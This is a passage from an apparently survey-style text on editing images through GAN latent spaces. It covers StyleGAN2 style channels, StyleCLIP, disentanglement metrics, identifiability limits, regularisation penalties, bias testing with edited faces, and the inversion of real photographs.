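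The attribute search found no clean single channel for the other ten attributes, among them "young", "chubby", "big lips" and "high cheekbones". Wu and colleagues explain that these attributes occur together with other features in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling. Because "young" has no single channel, making a face older means changing several, such as those for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. The region search did find channels for two of the ten, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows, so a failed search is weak evidence that no channel exists.

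### One channel compared with twenty units

In a Progressive GAN, zeroing 20 units removed only about half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches, while in StyleGAN2 a single channel can turn hair grey. The tasks partly explain this difference. Erasing trees requires turning off every unit that can draw them, but one unit with a strong influence on hair colour is enough to change it. In StyleGAN2 too, about 390 of the locally active channels affect hair as a whole, just as the living-room generator had 65 units for sofas in one layer.

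So the result supports a weaker claim than "one unit, one concept". Some units control one visible property of an object, but several units may control the same property, as the eight channels for bangs do. Some channels also have two labels. Channel 479 of layer 12 ranks first for both black and blond hair, and three of the four channels for a receding hairline are also listed for bangs. Better labels might be "how dark the hair is" and "how much hair covers the forehead". The researchers also note that the one channel they found for earrings changes gender too.

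The search was also selective. People inspected 30 candidates per attribute and kept those that worked, and more than two thirds of the face generator's 6,048 feature-map channels did not act consistently on any one region. Wu and colleagues report that single coordinates of W and W+ usually change several attributes at once, but these coordinates are a weak baseline because each one alters the style values of a whole layer or more. Random mixtures of channels from the same layer would be a fairer baseline, as in the rotation test for classifiers.

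### StyleCLIP: three ways to edit with text

Finding a channel still takes example images and some inspection. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents three methods that replace the examples with a written description, using CLIP to judge how well an image fits it.

Latent optimisation searches W+ separately for each pair of image and text prompt. It uses gradient descent to bring the generated image closer to the text in CLIP's space, while penalising large moves from the original code and changes to the person's identity. One edit takes about 98 seconds, and the result depends heavily on the penalty weights.

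The latent mapper is a network trained for a single text. Training takes 10 to 12 hours, after which the mapper computes a step in W+ for any image in 75 milliseconds. The steps for different faces were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.84 for the eight texts tested. This suggested that one fixed direction per text might work for all images.

The global-direction method finds such a direction in S:

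1. The user supplies a target, such as "a sports car", and a neutral description, "a car". The program puts each into a standard set of sentence templates, averages the CLIP vectors and subtracts the neutral average from the target average. Rescaled to length one, the difference is $\Delta t$.
2. For each channel $c$, the generator makes 100 pairs of images that differ only in that channel, lowered by five standard deviations in one image and raised by five in the other. The direction from the first image's CLIP vector to the second's is $\Delta i_c$.
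3. The relevance of the channel is the average agreement between its effect and the text:

$$R_c = \mathbb{E}\,[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t]$$

4. Channels with a relevance below a threshold $\beta$ drop out, and the rest form the direction:

$$\Delta s_c = \begin{cases} R_c & \text{if } |R_c| \ge \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The edited image is $G(s + \alpha \Delta s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The second step does not depend on the text, so it runs only once per generator. That run takes about four hours, and each edit afterward takes 72 milliseconds.

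Lowering the threshold strengthens the edit but adds side effects. Suppose "grey hair" has a relevance of 0.30 for a channel that controls hair colour, 0.12 for one that controls wrinkles and 0.08 for one that controls face shape. With $\beta = 0.2$, only the hair changes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the person also gets wrinkles, and with $\beta = 0.05$, the face changes shape as well. Patashnik and colleagues show this pattern in their example images. With the text "a photo of a male face", a high threshold changed only facial features, while a low one also changed hair length and facial hair. A user may want the lower threshold for an attribute such as age, which consists of several visible changes.

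Their demonstration keeps 20 channels by default for faces and 100 for cars and cats. At the default setting, a text edit of a face changes as many units as GAN Dissection ablated, though the 20 can lie in different layers.

### Where text-driven edits fail

The threshold removes channels with a small effect, but unwanted channels can have a large one. If a wrinkle channel moves images further towards "grey hair" in CLIP's space than a hair channel does, no value of $\beta$ can remove the wrinkle channel and keep the hair channel. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, where grey hair presumably appears mostly on older people. If so, $\Delta t$ itself points partly towards old age, and the edit tends to make faces look older. The generator can also learn a similar association from its training photographs.

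The method also assumes that a change in text and the matching change in images have the same direction in CLIP's space. Patashnik and colleagues expect this to hold only where CLIP had plenty of training data, and warn that when a text has few matching images, the edit may not reflect the text's meaning.

Other failures come from the generator. With one trained on wild animals, the global direction turned tigers into lions, which mainly requires new colours and textures, but sometimes failed to turn them into wolves, which also requires a different shape. It could give a face some general features of Donald Trump, such as blond hair, but not a recognisable likeness. The global direction and the latent mapper were compared on only a handful of pictures. The mapper captured his likeness better, perhaps because it adapts the step to each face, but it failed on the prompt "without wrinkles",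 for which the global direction removed the wrinkles and left most other attributes alone.

Later methods keep the idea and change how they compute the direction. *Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models* describes DeltaEdit, which learns from images how a change in CLIP features maps to a direction in S, then applies the same mapping to a change in text, so it also depends on the two kinds of change matching. Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, studied PPE, a framework designed to stop text edits from also changing other attributes. They found that its edits still changed too many latent values at once, and added an L1 penalty on the change. This penalty pushes small changes towards zero during optimisation, much as StyleCLIP's threshold removes them afterwards.

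### Choosing channels with different effects

Someone who wants to know everything that S can do faces thousands of channels, many with nearly the same effect. Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, proposed a way to pick a short, varied list without labels. They changed each channel in 128 random images, recorded where and how the images changed, and grouped channels with similar effects into clusters. A selection $P$ then earns a score with two parts. One measures how well the chosen channels represent all the others, and the other rewards variety:

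$$F_{\text{diversity}}(P) = \sum_{k} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{v \in C_k \cap P} r_v\Big)$$

Here $C_k$ is a cluster and $r_v$ measures how visibly channel $v$ changes the image. Because of the logarithm, a channel adds less to the score when the list already contains others from its cluster. Suppose the list already contains a background channel with $r = 5$. A second background channel with $r = 4$ adds log 10 − log 6 ≈ 0.51, while a mouth channel with $r = 3$ adds log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the mouth channel is added next. Adding the best remaining channel at each step guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible score. Without the variety term, the top 25 channels for faces covered only two regions.

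Twenty-five people rated the top ten edits from each of three methods on a scale from 1 to 5. This method averaged 4.32 for how well each edit kept to one attribute, compared with 2.91 for SeFa and 2.46 for GANSpace. It averaged 4.20 for how meaningful the edits were, compared with 3.26 for SeFa and 3.45 for GANSpace. Much of the advantage may come from S itself, since the other two methods used directions in W. A comparison of hair edits within S better isolates the effect of channel selection. People rated the variety of the three channels chosen by Simsar and colleagues at 4.35 and that of Wu and colleagues' top three at 2.68. But Wu and colleagues had ranked channels by how local they were and had not tried to make them varied.

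The clusters group similar pixel changes, so someone still has to decide what each one means. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to interpret the clusters and discard those without a clear meaning, then transfers the remaining edits to a diffusion model. Simsar and colleagues also left combinations of channels to future work, so their list has no single entry for ageing.

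### Recent studies of style channels

Two studies from 2025 suggest that facial movements depend on a fairly small set of channels. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) trained a network to copy the head pose and expression of a photograph onto a generated face by changing the face's style values. For each of ten photographs, they listed the 50 channels that changed most. Together, the lists contained only 94 distinct channels out of a possible 500. All ten edits started from the same face and came from the same network, so the overlap may partly reflect what that network learned.

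He and colleagues also related each layer to its generative field, the area of the picture that one value in the layer can affect. In their 256-pixel generator, this area is 251 pixels wide for the third convolution, 59 for the seventh and 11 for the eleventh, while the average face is about 142 pixels wide. Allowing changes only in the first three convolutions gave the best pose match (an error of 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the first eight) but a worse expression match (0.028, compared with 0.016). Changes restricted to late layers tore the face apart. A channel's layer therefore limits what the channel can control, regardless of the concept it is labeled with.

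Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, adapted the relevance score $\theta_u$ to monkeys. They looked for channels that were consistently unusual across expressions with an open mouth but not across those with a closed one, and did the same for closed versus open eyes. When they arranged test images of 20 animals by the average of the top five channels for each movement, the arrangement was largely as expected. Changing these averages opened the mouth or closed the eyes of a test face, but the researchers did not measure what else changed.

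Newer GANs also use style values. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built a generator without convolutions in which a style vector still sets a scale for each channel of every block. The same searches could in principle work on it, although its channels lack the limited receptive fields that tie a StyleGAN2 channel to details of a certain size.

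## Whether an edit changes only what it should

Wu and colleagues judged by eye which style channels changed only what they should, and most studies of latent directions also relied on people looking at examples. But people can miss a slightly older face or a changed background, so researchers have also proposed numerical measures. Some describe a whole latent space, and others score a single edit. A latent space can score well as a whole even if edits in it have side effects.

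### Path length and separability

Karras and colleagues introduced two measures along with StyleGAN. Perceptual path length tests whether the image changes smoothly as the code moves from one random point to another. If glasses appear halfway between two faces without glasses, the image has changed more than it needed to. In W, the measure is

$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right]$$

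Here $w_t$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line between two codes, $g$ turns it into an image, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The distance $d$ compares the features a classifier computes for two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. In Z, the path follows an arc instead of a straight line.

Linear separability tests whether a flat boundary can divide the codes by attribute. Classifiers label 200,000 generated faces for each of 40 attributes, and the half with the least confident labels drops out. An SVM then predicts each label from the code. The conditional entropy $H(Y_i|X_i)$ measures how much uncertainty about attribute $i$ remains once the SVM's prediction is known, and the score is

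$$\exp\Big(\sum_i H(Y_i|X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1. Lower is better for both measures.

| Generator and space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional generator, Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional generator with a mapping network, Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| The same generator, W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based generator without noise inputs, W | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| Final StyleGAN, W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

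The second and third rows compare Z and W within one generator, and W is far better on both measures. However, the exponential in the separability score exaggerates differences. A score of 170.29 is about 16 times as high as 10.78, but the total entropy behind it is only a little more than twice as high.

In the fourth row, W has the second-longest path in the table but the best separability. The final StyleGAN adds random noise at each layer to place details such as individual hairs. Without this noise, the generator has to derive those details from the code, so changing the code probably shifts them too, making the path longer.

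Path length measures smoothness and takes no account of attributes. If every step made a face slightly older and its glasses slightly thicker, the path could be short even though the two attributes never changed separately. A path can also be long when there is nothing to entangle. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles, Peebles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $G(z) = \beta z^3$, which has only one input, but its path can be made arbitrarily long by increasing $\beta$. Separability takes attributes into account, but only those with a classifier, and it does not test edits. InterFaceGAN's age edit in W still added glasses, even though W's boundaries were accurate.

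### Scores for individual coordinates

Eastwood and Williams proposed three further measures in 2018, known together as DCI. They require a model that predicts each attribute from the latent code, and a score for how much each prediction depends on each coordinate. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

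*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) defines the disentanglement of coordinate $i$ as one minus an entropy, which for $K$ attributes is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log_K p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of the coordinate's importance that goes to attribute $j$. With two attributes, a coordinate that matters only for glasses scores 1, and one that matters equally for glasses and age scores 0. A split of 90% to 10% scores 0.53, so even a small second role lowers the score considerably. Completeness applies the same formula to the coordinates that predict one attribute.

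Wu and colleagues computed these scores for a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. They generated 500,000 images and used 31 attributes that were neither very rare nor nearly universal. For each attribute, they kept the 2% of images with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest. The comparison with W+ needed a separate set of images, made by giving each layer a different random $w$, and covered 25 attributes. Scores from the two sets are not comparable.

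| Image set | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary images | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary images | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mixed codes | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mixed codes | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

S ranks first in both sets. In ordinary images, the style values are a linear function of $w$ plus a constant, so S cannot contain information that W lacks. Its advantage must come from how its coordinates divide that information.

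Z also determines the whole image apart from the noise, so its informativeness of 0.72 means that the information is harder to extract, not that it is missing. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) argue in *DCI-ES* that the original measures neglect this difficulty, and they add explicitness, a measure of how powerful a model must be to use the representation.

DCI has two further limits. A coordinate can help predict glasses because it controls age, so a coordinate that is important for predicting an attribute does not necessarily control it. The scores also describe single coordinates, while an edit can follow a direction that mixes many of them.

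### Side effects at equal strength

Attribute dependency, which Wu and colleagues introduced, scores the edit itself. It measures how much the other attributes change when an edit changes the target attribute by a fixed amount:

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \neq t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the target attribute, $k$ is the number of other attributes, and $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the classifier's raw score for attribute $i$. Dividing by $\sigma(l_i)$, the standard deviation of that score over many generated images, puts all attributes on the same scale. The published formula lacks the absolute-value signs, but without them a rise in one attribute would cancel a fall in another. A second version, max-AD, takes the largest change instead of the average.

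Suppose two edits each raise the score for grey hair by one standard deviation. The numbers below are invented.

| Change in standard deviations | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Glasses | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Smile | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mean-AD | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Max-AD | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The averages are equal, but edit A makes people look noticeably older. If the signs were kept, the averages would be 0.23 for edit A and 0.10 for edit B, and edit B would seem much cleaner than it is.

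Edits must also be compared at equal strength. Suppose edit C raised grey hair by only half a standard deviation and had a mean-AD of 0.2. It would look better than A and B, but at full strength its mean-AD would be about 0.4, assuming the side effects grow in proportion.

Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted the step for each image until the target score had moved by the intended amount, to within 5% of a standard deviation. They compared their single style channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on 3,000 images, for gender, grey hair and lipstick. The style channels had a lower mean-AD and max-AD for all three attributes at every strength tested, from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. To check for noise in the classifiers, they also scored copies of each face that differed only in the random noise inputs, and found that the scores changed slightly.

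This is good evidence for those three attributes, but each has a clean single channel. The comparison leaves out attributes such as "young" and "chubby", for which the search had found no such channel. A single average also hides which attributes changed. *What Makes a 3D Scene Editable?* (2026), a benchmark for 3D scene edits, therefore lists side effects individually, so readers can see when a colour edit also alters an object's shape.

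For faces, researchers often also check whether an edit preserves identity. A face-recognition network turns the original and edited images into vectors, and the distance between the vectors indicates how much the person's identity has changed. Wu and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between FaceNet vectors, and again editing their channels changed identity less than the other two methods did. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (He, Lesné and colleagues, 2025) uses one minus the cosine similarity of ArcFace vectors.

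Identity similarity can miss side effects, because a good face-recognition network ignores lighting, background and expression. The score can also fall because of the intended change itself. *Alterbute* (2026) describes this problem for objects, where similarity scores can fall after a requested change even though people still see the same object.

Identity is still worth measuring separately from realism and success. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compared ways of choosing settings for three methods that edit retinal images. For two of them, choosing settings by realism and success alone led to stronger edits than also considering identity. The weaker edits were almost as realistic and successful, and they preserved the eye's identity better. With one method's stronger settings, people judged more often that the edited image showed a different eye than that it showed the same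 one.

### Where side effects come from

Suppose an edit for age raises a classifier's score for glasses. The generator may have learned to associate age with glasses because older people in the training photographs wear them more often. The latent space may also be curved, so that a straight step changes only age at first but later adds glasses. Or the face may have no glasses, and the classifier may have mistaken wrinkles around the eyes for frames.

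The classifiers used to check an edit can be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could recognise lipstick on women but miss it on men, and their grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on women. They used changes in the classifier's raw score because these matched the visible change better than its yes-or-no answer did. A classifier trained on biased photographs can still indicate a side effect that didn't occur or miss a real one.

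An experiment could separate the three causes as follows:

1. People label the original and edited faces for glasses. If the classifier reports a change that people do not see, the classifier is at fault.
2. Researchers train a second generator on photographs in which glasses are equally common at every age, and fit a new age direction for it. Any side effect that disappears came from the correlation.
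3. In both generators, they compare one long straight step with many short ones, correcting the direction after each step to hold glasses fixed. If only the straight step adds glasses, curvature is at fault.

The second and third steps belong together because correlations can cause curvature, as in Karras and colleagues' example of the missing long-haired men.

Parts of this experiment have been done. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues removed the link between gloss and brushstrokes from their training images, and their model then captured the two in separate layers. But balanced data is not always enough to separate properties. Peebles and colleagues trained a Progressive GAN on computer-drawn scenes with two objects whose properties varied independently. One coordinate that partly controlled the height of the left object also changed the appearance of the right one. Correlations in the data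 can't explain this, though a direction fitted with labels might have separated the two objects.

### Why images alone cannot identify the attributes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can find the separate attributes without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

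The simplest case uses a code $z$ whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve. Let $G$ be a perfect generator in which $z_1$ controls age and $z_2$ controls glasses. Rotate the code with a matrix $Q$, and define a second generator that first undoes the rotation:

$$z' = Qz, \qquad G'(z') = G(Q^T z')$$

The probability of a code depends only on its length, which rotation does not change, so $z'$ has the same distribution as $z$, with covariance $QIQ^T = I$. Random codes therefore produce the same distribution of images through $G'$ as through $G$. But with a rotation of 45 degrees, moving the first coordinate of $z'$ changes both age and glasses. Someone who has only the images cannot tell which generator made them, so they cannot know which pair of coordinates is right.

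The theorem extends this to any distribution with independent entries. Infinitely many transformations of such a code make every new coordinate depend on every old one while leaving the distribution unchanged. If rotation would change the distribution, one can first convert each entry so that it follows a bell curve, then rotate the code and convert the entries back.

StyleGAN's Z space closely resembles the simple case. The first layer of its mapping network multiplies $z$ by a matrix $A$. Replacing $A$ with $AQ^T$ gives another StyleGAN with the same architecture and distribution of images, but with the coordinates of Z mixed.

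Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods for learning disentangled representations without labels. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven simple image collections, using six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Good settings for one collection helped little on another, where they equalled or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials when the measure stayed the same. These models were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, so the percentages do not apply directly to GANs.

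The proof does not rule out success in practice, because it allows any generator that produces the right images, however unnatural. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution. StyleGAN's design supplies assumptions that may favour this solution. Each coordinate of S scales one feature map, and the rest of the network generally cannot undo a rotation of those maps because of the non-linear functions between layers. This may be why S scores higher than W on disentanglement and completeness, even though the training images had no labels.

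The mapping network may have a similar effect. When Karras et al. increased its depth from zero layers to one, two and eight, separability improved from 9.88 to 6.81, 6.25 and 3.79. This fits their argument that training favours a straighter latent space W. He et al. point out that methods for finding directions without labels also rely on assumptions, for example that interesting directions are at right angles to each other or produce large variations.

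### Why right angles are not enough

Many methods make their directions orthogonal (at right angles to each other), but angles in W depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are orthogonal. If the mapping network doubled the first coordinate and the later layers halved it again, every image would stay the same, but the same two edits would now follow $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The cosine of the angle between them is $(4 - 1)/5 = 0.6$, so they are no longer orthogonal.

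Curvature can also produce side effects between orthogonal directions. As an invented example, suppose the age score is $z_1$ and the glasses score is $z_2 + 0.2\,z_1^2$. At the origin, the directions in which the two scores rise fastest are orthogonal. From there, a step of 1 along the age direction raises the glasses score by 0.2, but a step of 3 raises it by 1.8.

Peebles and colleagues saw a similar effect in BigGAN. They searched for mutually orthogonal directions and found ones for zoom, rotation and colour, but extreme zooms on golden retrievers still sometimes changed the background substantially.

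### Penalties during training

Instead of searching a finished generator for good directions, researchers can train the generator to separate attributes. The Hessian Penalty discourages coordinates from influencing each other's effects. For a single output value $G(z)$, the relevant quantity is a second derivative:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j}$$

If $H_{ij}$ is zero everywhere, the effect of changing $z_i$ does not depend on $z_j$. For $G = z_1 + z_2$ it is zero, and for $G = z_1 z_2$ it is 1. The penalty is the sum of squares over all pairs of different coordinates:

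$$\mathcal{L}_H = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}^2$$

Computing every pair would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues draw random vectors $v$ whose entries are each 1 or −1. The variance of $v^T H v$ over these vectors is exactly twice the penalty. They estimate $v^T H v$ by comparing the generator's output at $z$ with its output at one nearby point on each side. Two random vectors are usually enough. They apply the penalty to each value in the generator's early and middle layers and use the largest result.

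In one test, a Progressive GAN learned from a mixture of photographs and line drawings of shoes. No coordinate cleanly controlled the difference between them. After further training with the penalty, the image switched between drawing and photograph when one of the 12 coordinates crossed zero. On computer-drawn scenes that varied in four properties, six coordinates came to control the picture and the other six had almost no effect.

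The table compares generators after further training with and without the penalty. Image quality is FID, and lower is better in every column.

| Training images | Path length without penalty | Path length with penalty | FID without penalty | FID with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and drawings | 3154.1 | 554.1 | 10.8 | 17.3 |
| Scenes, four properties | 64.5 | 39.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Scenes, ten properties | 84.4 | 74.7 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
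| Scenes, one property | 30.3 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Paths became shorter in all four cases, but image quality fell in three. A generator can also lower the penalty by not using parts of the latent code, which may be why unneeded coordinates stopped affecting the image.

A coordinate can still change more than one attribute when the penalty is zero. Suppose the age attribute is $z_1 + z_2$ and the glasses attribute is $z_1 - z_2$. All second derivatives are zero, so the penalty is zero, but each coordinate changes both attributes. This is consistent with a failure that Peebles and colleagues report, in which a single coordinate controlled the colours of two objects that varied independently in the data.

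*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) criticises the Hessian Penalty for treating each output value separately, and proposes making the changes caused by different coordinates orthogonal across the whole output. The age and glasses example also satisfies this condition, because its changes, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, are orthogonal. Both penalties add the kind of assumptions that Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires, but neither identifies the attributes people have in mind.

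### Edited faces as tests for bias

Side effects matter most when somebody draws a conclusion from the edit. If a classifier for smiles changes its answer when a face gains makeup, it appears to be biased. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, researchers tested a smile classifier $f$ in this way and measured

$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

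where $d$ is the direction for the edited attribute. A large value has two possible explanations. The classifier may respond to makeup, or it may respond to something else that the edit changed. The makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard or altered the length of the hair, so the result could not show that makeup alone was responsible. The mouths looked unchanged in the images that the researchers inspected, but they left a larger test with human raters to future work.

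Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, fitted StyleGAN2 directions to human labels for 5,000 faces and made the directions orthogonal. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people labelled each face for every attribute, and the researchers used these labels instead of the attributes the edits were meant to produce.

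The researchers tested two gender classifiers. On real photographs of members of parliament, both made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender had significant effects. The researchers suggest that hair length explains the difference, because few light-skinned women in the real photographs had short hair. If so, the classifiers mistook short-haired women for men, which looked like an effect of skin colour in the real photographs.

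To allow for unwanted changes, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts errors from all the labelled attributes together. In its simplest form, the error on image $i$ is

$$e_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_{ij}$ indicates whether attribute $j$ is present, $\beta_j$ is its estimated effect and $\epsilon_i$ is the remaining error. This works only for attributes that somebody has labelled, and only if the model describes their combined effects well.

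Two side effects remained. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which probably helped the classifiers recognise him as male and hid any effect of long hair. Making a dark-skinned man look female tended to add earrings, which nobody had labelled. If the classifiers used earrings as a cue, they would have made fewer errors on dark-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the real photographs. The finding that skin colour hardly matters is therefore less secure than the regression suggests.

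Newer generators have not removed the problem. *GANDiff FR* (2025) attributes about 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition to lighting, using 10,000 generated faces in which lighting, pose and expression are meant to vary independently. The estimate is less reliable if changing one of these also changes another. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) starts from real photographs and restricts edits to the face, but warns that the edits may still change apparent age, expression, hair or the collar. It therefore presents its results as differences under one editing procedure, not as estimates of bias in the wider population.

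## Editing real photographs and newer image generators

Most of the edits described so far started from an image that the generator had made, so the researchers already had its latent code. For a photograph, they must first find a latent code, and how well this step works limits what every GAN method can do with real pictures.

### Finding a code for a photograph

Inversion by optimisation is a search. The program generates an image from some starting code, measures how far it is from the photograph $x$, and adjusts the code by gradient descent to reduce the difference:

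$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; d\big(x,\, G(w)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a perceptual distance like the one used for path length. In StyleGAN, the search usually also adjusts the random noise inputs. These need their own penalty, because otherwise the search can store important details of the photograph in the noise, where edits to $w$ can't change them.

The alternative is an encoder, a network that learns from many images to output the code directly. It needs only a single pass instead of a search, so it is much faster, but it usually reproduces the photograph less exactly. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), Tov, Alaluf and colleagues argue that an encoder's codes are also easier to edit. The encoder's output changes fairly smoothly with its input, so its codes stay within a compact region, whereas a search can end almost anywhere. Some methods combine the two by starting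 the search from an encoder's code.

### Why W+ reproduces better and edits worse

Abdal and colleagues used W+ because codes in W reproduced photographs poorly, but the extra freedom allows codes unlike any the generator received in training. During training, every layer received the same $w$, and every $w$ came from the mapping network. A code in W+ can give different layers different vectors, and the mapping network might never produce any of them. The search finds a code that reproduces the photograph, but nothing ensures that nearby codes produce plausible images.

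Tov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between distortion (the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction) and editability. To demonstrate it, they generated a car from a code in W and edited it, then inverted the same picture into W+ and applied the same edits. The two starting images looked alike, but the cars edited from W+ came out warped. Because the picture and the edits were the same, the warping must come from the code. The evidence is a set of example images, which show that the effect exists but not how large it is.

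Their own encoder, e4e, stays close to W. It outputs one vector and a set of offsets for the other layers:

$$(w,\; w + \Delta_1,\; \dots,\; w + \Delta_{N-1})$$

Training lets the offsets grow only gradually. An adversarial penalty, like the one used to train a GAN, pushes each vector towards those the mapping network produces. Tov and colleagues report that this makes edits better but reconstruction slightly less accurate.

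### Adapting the generator to the photograph

Pivotal tuning avoids much of this compromise by changing the generator. Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, first search W for a code $w_p$, the pivot, which gives a similar but inexact picture. They then hold the code fixed and adjust the generator's weights $\theta$ until it reproduces the photograph:

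$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; d\big(x,\, G(w_p; \theta)\big) + \lambda \lVert x - G(w_p; \theta) \rVert^2$$

They compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board to make up for a near miss. The code stays in W, where edits work well, so ordinary latent directions can change the tuned picture.

Tuning can also spoil images made from other codes, especially when the generator has to learn several people at once. To prevent this, Roich and colleagues draw a random code $w_z$ and take a step of fixed length $\alpha$ from the pivot towards it:

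$$w_r = w_p + \alpha\, \frac{w_z - w_p}{\lVert w_z - w_p \rVert}$$

An extra term penalises any difference between the images that the original and tuned generators make from $w_r$.

The table compares reconstructions of celebrity portraits by a StyleGAN2 trained on a different collection of faces. Lower is better for the first two measures, and higher is better for identity.

| Method | Perceptual distance | Mean squared error | Identity similarity |
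|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation in W | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| e4e encoder | 0.40 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Optimisation in W+ | 0.34 | 0.043 | 0.85 |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.90 |

Pivotal tuning should do best in this comparison because it fits the generator's weights to the same image it is scored on. It matters more whether the image can still be edited well. Roich and colleagues report better edits than with the other inversion methods, including changes of pose, age and expression. They could also edit faces with heavy make-up that the other methods failed to reproduce. The choice of pivot matters, since tuning from a random or average code did not work.

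In 2019, Bau and colleagues adapted a generator to a single photograph in an interactive tool that built on GAN Dissection. The tool tunes a Progressive GAN to reproduce the user's photograph, and the user can then add or remove objects by switching units on or off in a chosen area. According to Roich and colleagues, Bau's group warned that updating the weights directly makes the generator oversensitive to small changes in its input, which leads to unrealistic artifacts. Roich and colleagues later updated the weights directly and did not have this problem. They credit StyleGAN's disentangled latent space, in which small changes of appearance leave the edits intact. Both groups may be right, since they used different generators and different kinds of edit.

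### A GAN built from transformers

Hyun and colleagues built a generator without convolutions, which can be used to test whether these methods depend on StyleGAN's design. It turns 64 random numbers and an ImageNet class into a picture. The two strongest components that GANSpace found in the generator's W space produced a smooth zoom, and StyleCLIP changed pictures to match a text.

The evidence is again a set of example images, with no measurement of side effects. Zooming is also an easy case, since GANSpace had already found a zoom component in BigGAN. The examples show that both methods can work without convolutions, but not that the edits are as clean as in StyleGAN2.

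In a plain version of the generator, the early blocks did very little. Their activations were nearly the same for different random codes, and skipping one barely changed the picture. Editing only the early layers, as GANSpace does to turn a head without changing other features, would therefore have had little effect. Hyun and colleagues fixed this by also training the generator on rough pictures taken from intermediate blocks, which made the early blocks contribute much more.

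### Why a diffusion model has no single code

Diffusion models start from a grid of random noise and remove some of it at each of many steps, using the same network every time. With a common sampler called DDIM, which can run without adding fresh randomness, a step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

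where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the network believes is in $x_t$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. $P_t$ is the network's current estimate of the finished picture, and $D_t$ puts back the noise that should remain after this step.

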